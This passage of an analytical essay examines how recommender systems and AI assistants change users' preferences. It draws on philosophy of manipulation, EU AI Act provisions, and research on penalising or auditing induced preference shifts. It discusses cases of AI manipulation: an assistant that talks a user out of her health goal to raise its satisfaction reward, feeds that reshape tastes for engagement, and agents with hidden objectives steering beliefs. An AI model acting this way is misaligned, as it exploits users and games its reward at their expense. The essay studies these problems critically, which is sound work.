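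Their own account is closest to the idea of trickery. Manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand her decision. The weakness may be general, such as the tendency to let an arbitrary number sway judgments about price, or personal, such as a particular fear. Deception is one form of manipulation, but true statements can also manipulate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about recent plane crashes to keep you from flying.

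This account handles some cases better than the idea of bypassing reason. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet works largely by disgust and may give smokers no new information, yet it isn't clearly manipulative, and most people can see what it is for. Susser and colleagues also consider nutrition labels acceptable because the labels help people make an informed choice. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though the benefit may justify it. So on their view, being manipulative counts against an influence but doesn't necessarily make it wrong overall.

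Open influence is the main difficulty for accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues suspect that in apparent cases of open manipulation, somebody has tried to hide the influence and failed, but Gorin's employee isn't hiding anything. People would seem to hold against him that he exploited his colleague's weakness. This objection is missed if we say only that he coerced her, if she can't resist, or that she acted on a bad reason, if she can.

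The same problem affects AI systems that build habits. Many participants in the digital addiction experiment set limits on their own screen time, so they evidently knew something about the pull of their apps. The warmer assistants that Kirk and colleagues tested joked and expressed feelings openly. If influence is covert whenever users don't know its detailed mechanism, both cases still count as covert, but so does nearly all software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore recommends covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

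Susser and colleagues also argue that online manipulation threatens people's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that only empirical tests can show that it does. The objection has some merit, because a hidden influence may have little effect. The slanted video recommendations in Liu and colleagues' experiments barely changed viewers' opinions, whether or not they noticed the slant.

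*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation in a way that fits such tests, as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. It treats a shift in belief as a measurable sign of the effect. It cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. This measure works in an experiment because the researchers know which systems have a hidden objective. Outside experiments, a shift in belief can't identify manipulation, since the conversations that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories also shifted beliefs.

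### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

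The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone aimed at it. But the word "purposefully" still applies to the technique. "Strengthening the EU AI Act", which discussed the draft law, proposes interpreting that word using the notion of intent described above, so that a systematic pattern would count as purposeful and a chance event wouldn't.

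The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) say that the Act's bans protect people's autonomy, decision-making and free choices. If a general-purpose chatbot may use manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, its provider should take proportionate measures before release, such as technical safeguards and more user control. The guidelines also advise interpreting the bans narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. About a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

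Alice's case would test several parts of this definition. She orders food she wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and given her health problems, the harm could be significant. But a lawyer for the company would ask how soothing her had impaired her ability to make an informed decision, particularly if everything the assistant told her was true.

A slow change of taste is harder still to fit under the article, which covers behaviour and decisions but doesn't mention preferences. A woman who has gradually come to love short videos may be making a well-informed decision, judged by what she now wants, when she watches them every evening, so a regulator would probably have to find earlier decisions that the feed had distorted. According to the Act's preamble, the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as those on consent, even though such treatment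 often aims to change what a patient wants.

### How values can change legitimately

Influence can fall short of manipulation and still leave a person with values that are hardly her own, so a definition of manipulation covers only part of the problem. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann starts from the premise that values are malleable. She argues that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems will affect both. Designers can therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate change or by preventing legitimate change. On her view, whether a change is legitimate depends a lot on whether the person can still direct how her own values develop.

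Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who described one way of doing this in *Aspiration* (2018). An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, a student in a classical music class may sense that the music is worth loving but find most of it dull. She can't give a music lover's reasons for listening, and may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. Callard thinks the student can still act rationally, on "proleptic" (forward-looking) reasons, which concern a value she knows she doesn't yet appreciate. This partly answers L. A. Paul's doubt about decisions that change the self, because the student learns to value music step by step and can stop if it disappoints her.

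Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes nearly the opposite process. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and thinks the person doesn't choose them. They form without her noticing, because wanting what she can't have is uncomfortable. By contrast, he considers deliberately training oneself to want what is possible compatible with autonomy. For example, a man might teach himself to enjoy the small town he has to live in.

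Elster's account suggests testing whether the fox wants grapes again once he can reach them. He would if his preference was adaptive, but not if he had learned something about grapes that put him off them. To test Alice's preference in the same way, one could offer her healthy cooked meals that were as cheap and easy to get as fast food. If her health goal revived, she had probably given it up because it was hard to meet, and the assistant had helped her feel better about failing. But if she kept ordering burgers, that wouldn't rule out manipulation, which can also have lasting effects.

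Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person's attitude to her own desires is what matters. Two people addicted to the same drug may crave it equally, but one wishes the craving didn't move him to act, while the other is glad it does. Alice's original instruction expressed a meta-preference of this kind. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George applied the idea to markets. A firm that makes people crave its snacks harms those who would rather not crave them and pays nothing for the harm, just as a factory may pay nothing for its smoke.

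An economist can use George's argument to object to a created want without claiming to know better than the buyer, but only while the buyer still objects to that want. A system that made Alice crave burgers and also made her glad to crave them would leave no conflict between her desires. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related doubt in 1975, asking why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire.

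### Five criteria and four cases

These accounts suggest several criteria for legitimate change. We can test them on four invented cases.

A woman who finds classical music dull takes lessons because she wants to love it. Her teacher plays her the same string quartets for months. She comes to love them and pays for another year of lessons.

A man with depression wants nothing to do with other people and would say he doesn't want to become sociable. He agrees to see a therapist only because his sister insists. The therapist, whose pay doesn't depend on what the man comes to want, helps him examine his belief that everyone finds him tiresome, and he begins to want company.

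A woman used to read novels in the evening, until a feed that maximises viewing time gave her a taste for short videos. She never asked for this change, but she is content with it.

Alice's assistant talks her out of her health goal because doing so raises her satisfaction, which its developers reward. Everything it tells her is true, for example that constant worry is unpleasant and that a single burger does little harm.

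None of the four people would have changed without the influence. In the table, the teacher's and the therapist's influence counts as legitimate, and the feed's and the assistant's does not. These judgments are intuitions, and someone who thinks the contented viewer has no grounds for complaint would fill in that viewer's column differently.

| Criterion for legitimate change | Music teacher | Therapist | Feed | Assistant |
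|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person endorses it afterwards | Right | Right | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts |
| The person endorsed it beforehand | Right | Wrongly rejects | Right | Right |
| The person would have changed anyway | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly rejects | Right | Right |
| It came about through reasons the person could inspect | Wrongly rejects | Right | Right | Wrongly accepts |
| The influencer gained nothing from its direction | Wrongly rejects | Right | Right | Right |

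A person's later approval of a change in their values can't show that the change was legitimate, because the change may also have altered the values they use to judge it. For the same reason, an assistant trained on a person's final verdict can score better by changing that person's values. Later regret is more useful as evidence. If the music student regretted her new taste, that would count against her teacher, even though her being happy with it wouldn't clear him.

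Alice's instruction appeals to the standard of endorsement beforehand, which gets three cases right. It fails for the man with depression because his illness affects what he can endorse. Someone who cares a lot about consent might accept this result and say that the therapist should have waited. That position is consistent, but it would let the judgments a person makes at his worst override all his later ones.

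All four changes fail the criterion that the person would have changed anyway. That is the right result for the feed and the assistant, but it doesn't distinguish them from the teacher. The criterion can also be too permissive. Many people abandon diets, and if Alice would have abandoned hers within the year, what the assistant did would pass, even if it lied to her.

The assistant passes the test of giving reasons that a person can inspect, even though this test seems the best protection against manipulation. Alice can check every statement it makes and find it true, but she is less likely to notice what it leaves out. The teacher fails the test because the student came to find the quartets beautiful mostly through repetition and familiarity, and no argument could have made them beautiful to a beginner. Callard would say that the student had a reason all along but could only partly state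 it. If we accept such partial reasons, the teacher passes, but a cult could describe its newest member's vague longing in much the same way.

The criterion about gain applies to the influencer rather than the person influenced, so it still works when the influence has changed her standards. The teacher fails it only because his student's new love of music brings him a year's fees, and on a fixed salary he would pass. The criterion also misses manipulation that doesn't benefit the manipulator. A man who lies to a friend to free her from a religion he thinks is bad for her is manipulating her, even if he gains nothing.

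### Combining the criteria

Requiring several of these criteria at once never gets all four cases right, because only endorsement afterwards accepts both the teacher and the therapist, and any added requirement excludes at least one of them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they changed. Requiring approval both times would accept the music teacher but reject the other three cases, including the therapist.

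A test that requires only one of two conditions does better. A change is legitimate if the person endorsed it beforehand or if the influencer gained nothing from its direction. The teacher meets the first condition, the therapist meets the second, and the feed and the assistant meet neither. This test makes some sense, because we worry less about who profits from a change if the person asked for it, and if she didn't, we want the influencer to have nothing to gain.

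But with five criteria to combine, it is easy to find a rule that fits four cases. This one allows the friend's lies about religion, so it would also need a ban on deception. A man might also join a programme to become more disciplined and end up unable to disobey its leader. The rule allows this too, provided he endorsed the change as he understood it. Ammann's concern for self-direction would help here, because the man can no longer reconsider.

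Another check is to tell people how an influence worked and what the influencer gained, then see whether the new preference survives. The music student would probably still love the quartets after hearing that her teacher relied on repetition. Alice might reconsider if she learned that the assistant soothed her because doing so raised its score. "DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster" studies a version of this check by testing whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics reduces the shift in people's beliefs. A developer could run a similar experiment on preferences by disclosing the influence to a random half of users. The disclosure would have to come early, because someone who has enjoyed short videos for five years may no longer mind when she learns exactly how the feed shaped her taste.

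### The five conditions of "Constructive Alignment"

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into five conditions that a system's policy must meet, including the three limits already applied to Bob. They call these conditions meta-preferences, but designers choose the conditions, which may not match what a particular person prefers about her own preferences.

| Condition | What someone would have to measure | Main obstacle |
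|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How far her momentary wants, goals, commitments and values favour different choices | A single choice may come from any of them |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied she is at the end with what happened | The influence may have produced her approval |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences differ from what they would have been under a baseline policy | Nobody observes both, so it takes a comparison group |
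| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences | Somebody must know the truth and which beliefs matter |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control she has over what happens next, including what she comes to believe and want | Nobody can list the futures open to her |

Epistemic integrity, the rule against increasing factual errors, is the easiest to measure, at least for beliefs about future events. A standard measure squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that a year of fast food would worsen her blood test, and it does. Her error is 0.2², or 0.04. If the assistant had first persuaded her to lower her estimate to 50%, her error would have been 0.25, and the assistant would have broken the rule. If it had left her estimate unchanged and only distracted her from it, it would have complied.

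Manipulation can make a person's preferences more coherent. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring conflict by comparing the choices that each layer of preference would make. One measure they mention, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can be scaled to run from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. Suppose Alice's momentary wants favour the burger 90% of the time and her commitment to health favours it 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.53. If the assistant talks her out of the commitment, so that both layers favour the burger 90% of the time, the divergence falls to 0. Kanwal and Tran hope that systems will help people bring their goals into line with their deeper commitments, but the divergence falls to 0 whether Alice's wants change to match her commitment or her commitment changes to match her wants.

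Bounded influence has the most detailed formula. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ the baseline. With a distance measure $d$, the condition is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

A company could estimate $\Delta(t)$ with a randomised comparison group, but the formula compares averages. If a feed moved half its users 0.3 to the left and half 0.3 to the right, the average would not change and the measured influence would be zero. Researchers would have to compare people with similar starting views, and even then they would miss opposite effects among those people.

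The two limits also don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but $\Delta(t)$ is the whole gap at time $t$, so a gap that builds up over ten years breaks the limit just as a sudden one does. A limit on speed would have to bound how much the gap grows at each step. The total $B$ counts a lasting change again at every step. A music student whose taste moved by 0.2 and stayed there would use up 0.2 of the budget each week, or 10.4 over a year, although she changed only once. A passing craze of the same size would use up far less.

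Empowerment has no finished formula. The idea is that the less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep her options open. This protects people whose preferences are hard for the system to infer. In the model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, however, an assistant can estimate a person's values accurately partly because it keeps them from changing. Such an assistant would be confident about her preferences, so this condition would do little to make it keep her options open.

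Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and leave the distance measures and the baseline open. They also acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor baseline if their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The choice of baseline can decide a case by itself. The music teacher has a large influence compared with no lessons but almost none compared with another good teacher. The feed would also pass if the baseline were a rival feed that gave people the same taste for short videos. A designer who compares the teacher with other teachers but the feed with an evening of novels must already think that music lessons are an acceptable way to change someone and that the feed isn't.

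## Methods for limiting a system's influence on preferences

To apply a limit like the ones Kanwal and Tran propose, a designer has to estimate how much a system will change people's preferences, preferably before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting this change from records of how people used earlier systems. The designer can then penalise a new system for shifting people's preferences too far from a course that seems safe.

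### Predicting preference change

A platform's records show which items it offered a person and which one she picked, but not her preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate her preferences from her history. The network produces probabilities for what she will prefer at the next step, and a choice model uses these probabilities to predict what she will pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what people actually picked.

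To predict the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet, the designer lets it recommend items to a simulated person. The network predicts which item she would choose, the designer adds that choice to her history, and the process repeats. Doing this for many simulated people gives an estimate of how the new recommender would change their preferences.

The researchers tested the method on artificial users, because with real people they couldn't have checked the estimates against true preferences. Their data consisted of 10,000 histories of 10 steps each. The users changed their tastes according to a model adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences. Users with certain tastes chose more consistently, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes.

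The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that was given exactly how the users changed. It also did well with a somewhat mistaken choice model. Worse choice models predicted users' choices less accurately, so Carroll and colleagues suggest using predictive accuracy to find a better model. This can remove some mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that two accounts of a person can predict the same choices while differing completely on what she wants.

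### Penalising unusual change

Carroll and colleagues measure how far a recommender takes people's preferences from "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful, without trying to define good preference change. In one safe shift, the person keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences develop as they would if a recommender showed her items at random. They use the random case as a rough substitute for an ideal that nobody can observe, which is how her preferences would develop if she could survey the whole catalogue and had full control over what she came to like.

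Let $\hat r_t(u,\pi)$ be the value that someone with preferences $u$ would put on the item the user picks at step $t$ under recommender $\pi$. The distance from a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi},\pi) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}},\pi)\big]$$

Suppose a woman values an evening's videos at 8, but would have valued them at 3 with the preferences she started with. The distance for that evening is 5. The measure covers only what she picks, so the distance stays the same even if the feed has also made her lose interest in novels, which it never offers.

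The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement. In the experiment, this amounted to maximising the equally weighted sum of three scores: the value of the user's picks according to her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Value of what users picked | One-step horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | One-step horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
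|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and pushed users' preferences towards a single point. The one-step system did the same to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept changes in users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

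The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly that sum. The rise shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of how well a system serves people. The experiment also involved no real users. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. A company that cared only about engagement would do better with the one-step system and no penalty.

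These scores also assume that the designer knows exactly how users' preferences develop. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation using the network's estimates, and trained some systems entirely on simulated users.

| Long-horizon system | True sum | Sum estimated by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the users, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
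| Trained in simulation, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in simulation, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates rank each penalised system above its unpenalised counterpart, so a designer can use them to choose between the two. But they make the unpenalised systems look much safer than they are. A company that required an estimated score of at least 7 before release would approve a system whose true score was 3.36.

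That system also shows a risk of the method. It learned to shift users' preferences by practising on the network, so a model built to predict preference change can also help a company cause it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems with detailed models of individuals might gradually steer people towards commercially or politically useful preferences. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to serve wishes it had shaped.

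The penalty also applies to some good influences, as Carroll and colleagues accept. For example, the student who learned to love string quartets ended up with tastes far from her initial boredom, and probably far from the tastes she would have developed with random playlists.

### Removing the incentive

A penalty can give a system a reason to hide a good argument from someone it might persuade. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to give the system no reason either to change people's preferences or to preserve them. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. A path-specific objective calculates the reward for an action as if the action had no effect on the delicate part:

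$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action being considered and $\pi$ is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had taken a default action $\bar a$ instead. Everything else in the calculation depends on the real action, $a$.

The news app could keep getting three clicks a day from a reader, or it could change her views with 10 days of dull articles that get one click a day, and then get five a day. With her old views, she would have clicked on only one of those later articles a day. A third plan is to show her exciting articles that get 3.2 clicks a day with her current views but also change those views within 10 days, after which she clicks on five a day.

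| Plan for 30 days | Actual clicks | Clicks counted as if her views had not changed | Do her views change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary articles | 90 | 90 | No |
| Dull articles that change her views | 110 | 30 | Yes |
| Exciting articles that change her views | 132 | 96 | Yes |

If only the first two plans are available, an app that maximises clicks changes her views, but an app with the path-specific objective does not. If the third plan is also available, both apps change her views. The path-specific objective doesn't reward the change, but the app still chooses the third plan's articles because she already likes them.

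Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions. But some political views shifted within seven weeks in the experiment on X's feed, so that stability is hard to take for granted.

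The method also lets a system build on changes it caused by accident. In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot could push him into the river. If the robot's reward is calculated as if he were still on the path, it takes the long way. But if it pushes him in by accident, it then takes the short way. This flexibility is useful when a reader discovers gardening through a friend and her news app adapts. But the app would also adapt to an interest it had given her unintentionally, and might then strengthen it.

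Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They tried three assumptions about how users' interests would have developed: that interests stayed as they were at the start, that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more, or that interests changed as they would under random recommendations. The objectives slowed the drift in interests under all three assumptions, with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping also slowed the drift at first, but led to more drift in the end.

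None of the methods stopped the drift, because simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a random recommender changed their interests. This matters for Carroll and colleagues' "natural" preference shifts, because random recommendations are an influence too. If a catalogue is mostly short comedy clips, choosing from it at random may give people a taste for them.

Applying the method to real people would also require evidence that no experiment can supply directly. Filling in the table for the dull articles would require a reader who had seen 10 days of them and kept her old views. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. A designer would therefore need a model of the user, as with the penalty, and would also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate. The same difficulty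 affects counterfactual reward learning, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of their approach.

### Asking people instead of watching them

Platforms have tried the simpler remedy of asking users what they think of the items they see. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A model trained on the answers predicts how people would rate other videos. The ranking system then gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones.

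According to the answers, Facebook's previous rule was right 48.3% of the time when it classified a video as matching someone's interests, while the new model was right 63.2% of the time. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

This is good evidence that asking people can correct a system's mistakes about what they like now, but asking gives little protection against a system that changes what they like. The woman whose feed gave her a taste for short videos would truthfully answer that they match her interests very well. If the feed made her taste stronger, her ratings would probably rise.

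The choice of survey question can also reintroduce engagement as a criterion. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), another study at Meta, compared three questions, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from users in 18 countries. One asked whether a video matched the user's interests, another whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers favoured the third because it best predicted whether users came back the next day.

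Someone who feels unable to stay away could give the highest answer to that question and still think the video was a waste of time. People's average answers to the two questions, compared within the same types of content, had a correlation of 0.63, so the questions overlap but measure different things. Kirk and colleagues' distinction between liking and wanting suggests why a designer might prefer to ask whether a video was worth someone's time.

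In a 14-day test, using the question about returning reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6 percentage points and slightly increased sessions per user. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish effects on users' longer-run value and suggest tracking how people's intentions change over time.

Other platforms report similar gains over similarly short periods. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a ranking system that used questionnaire answers increased both satisfaction and watch time on a short-video platform. The paper interprets this as a sign of "sustained user value", but the test lasted seven days. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tried to correct for bias in satisfaction data and also reported improvements in every measure after seven days. These results are encouraging for companies because satisfaction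 and engagement rose together. They don't show what a company would do if users' survey answers suggested showing them less of something they kept watching.

A stated goal could help in that case. A user might tell an app that she wants to spend half an hour a day on it and read more long articles. Unlike an answer about tonight's video, her goal could still be evidence against the feed after her tastes had changed. The published tests described here asked about single videos, and the "Not Interested" button described in Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) also records a reaction to a single recommendation. There seems to be no published test of a large platform that ranks by users' long-term goals. Such a platform would have to decide when to let people revise their goals, as Alice's assistant does.

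An outside group has tested ranking for social outcomes over a longer period. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment in which a browser extension changed the social media feeds of 9,386 desktop users for six months around the 2024 US election. The experiment compared five alternative rankings with a control group across three platforms. The alternative rankings reduced a prespecified index of polarisation. Designers who rank for less polarisation are still trying to influence people, though, and they should expect the same questions about who chose the direction of that influence.

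### Training signals for assistants

Developers of assistants face the same problem with reward models, since people often like answers that weaken their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether a reward model used to train assistants shares this tendency. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for the assistant to disempower the user, for example by making a decision for them. The test generated several replies to each conversation and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies simulates stronger training on that model's scores.

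The reward model sometimes scored a potentially disempowering reply above a better one. The conversations were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The paper concludes that standard training may not reliably reduce the problem if the data mainly capture immediate satisfaction, and it proposes rewarding empowerment directly. To do that, a developer would need a measure of empowerment that a model couldn't score well on by handing every decision back to a user who had asked for advice.

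Another approach warns the user without changing the assistant, as the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* does. That study measures only beliefs. A designer who wanted to protect preferences would have to measure them separately and over a longer time, because an AI companion can make someone want its company without telling her anything false.

### What an audit would need

Before release, an auditor would need to know what the system maximises, over what period, and how the company chooses between versions. With records of what earlier systems offered and what users clicked, the auditor could simulate the new system and compare it with several baselines. If the system looks harmful only against random recommendations, or only against no change, the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline, which the company should have to defend.

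The simulation should also allow for people who resist influence, which many models leave out by assuming that users always absorb what they see. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who adapt their behaviour to the recommender, and compares how far their opinions drift under different strategies.

After release, the auditor would need a randomly chosen comparison group that doesn't get the system or gets a simpler version of it. Both groups should answer the same questions before they start, at intervals over a year or more, and again some months after everyone has stopped using the system. The last survey would help to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. The questions should cover things that the system doesn't offer, such as novels, and should ask separately about beliefs and skills, so that the auditor can distinguish changes in taste from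 other changes.

Kanwal and Tran separate the choices an algorithm makes from the interface its designers put around it, because both can influence preferences. An auditor could randomise the two independently, giving some users a new ranking with the old interface and others the old ranking with a new interface. If people's preferences changed only with the new interface, retraining the algorithm would not solve the problem. Kanwal and Tran also argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a calculator app wouldn't need this kind of audit but a companion that people talk to every day would.

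A year-long audit needs many participants. The effects of X's feed on political attitudes were about a tenth of a standard deviation. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size at the usual 5% significance level. If only one person in ten answers the final survey, the auditor has to start with about 63,000 per group. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and weighting the answers corrects only for differences that the auditor has recorded.

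Surveys may well get few responses. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research, whose designers wanted to use surveys to track long-term effects such as the development of new interests. Very few readers engaged with the weekly surveys, even though they were kept short, and the designers were considering paying people to respond. Paying participants makes outside audits expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying them at about $50,000 per ranking algorithm for a planned four-month test.

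A large platform could do this much more easily. Meta already surveys users every day and runs tests on millions of them, so it could run some of those tests for a year and ask about preferences at the end. Its published results cover ratings, engagement, retention and the quality of content. The closest thing to such an audit is probably its work with outside researchers during the 2020 election, which measured political attitudes but was a single project lasting about three months. Companies may do more in private, but there is no public evidence that any company or regulator routinely measures whether these systems change what people want. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't require this either, since the ban concerns distorted behaviour and decisions.
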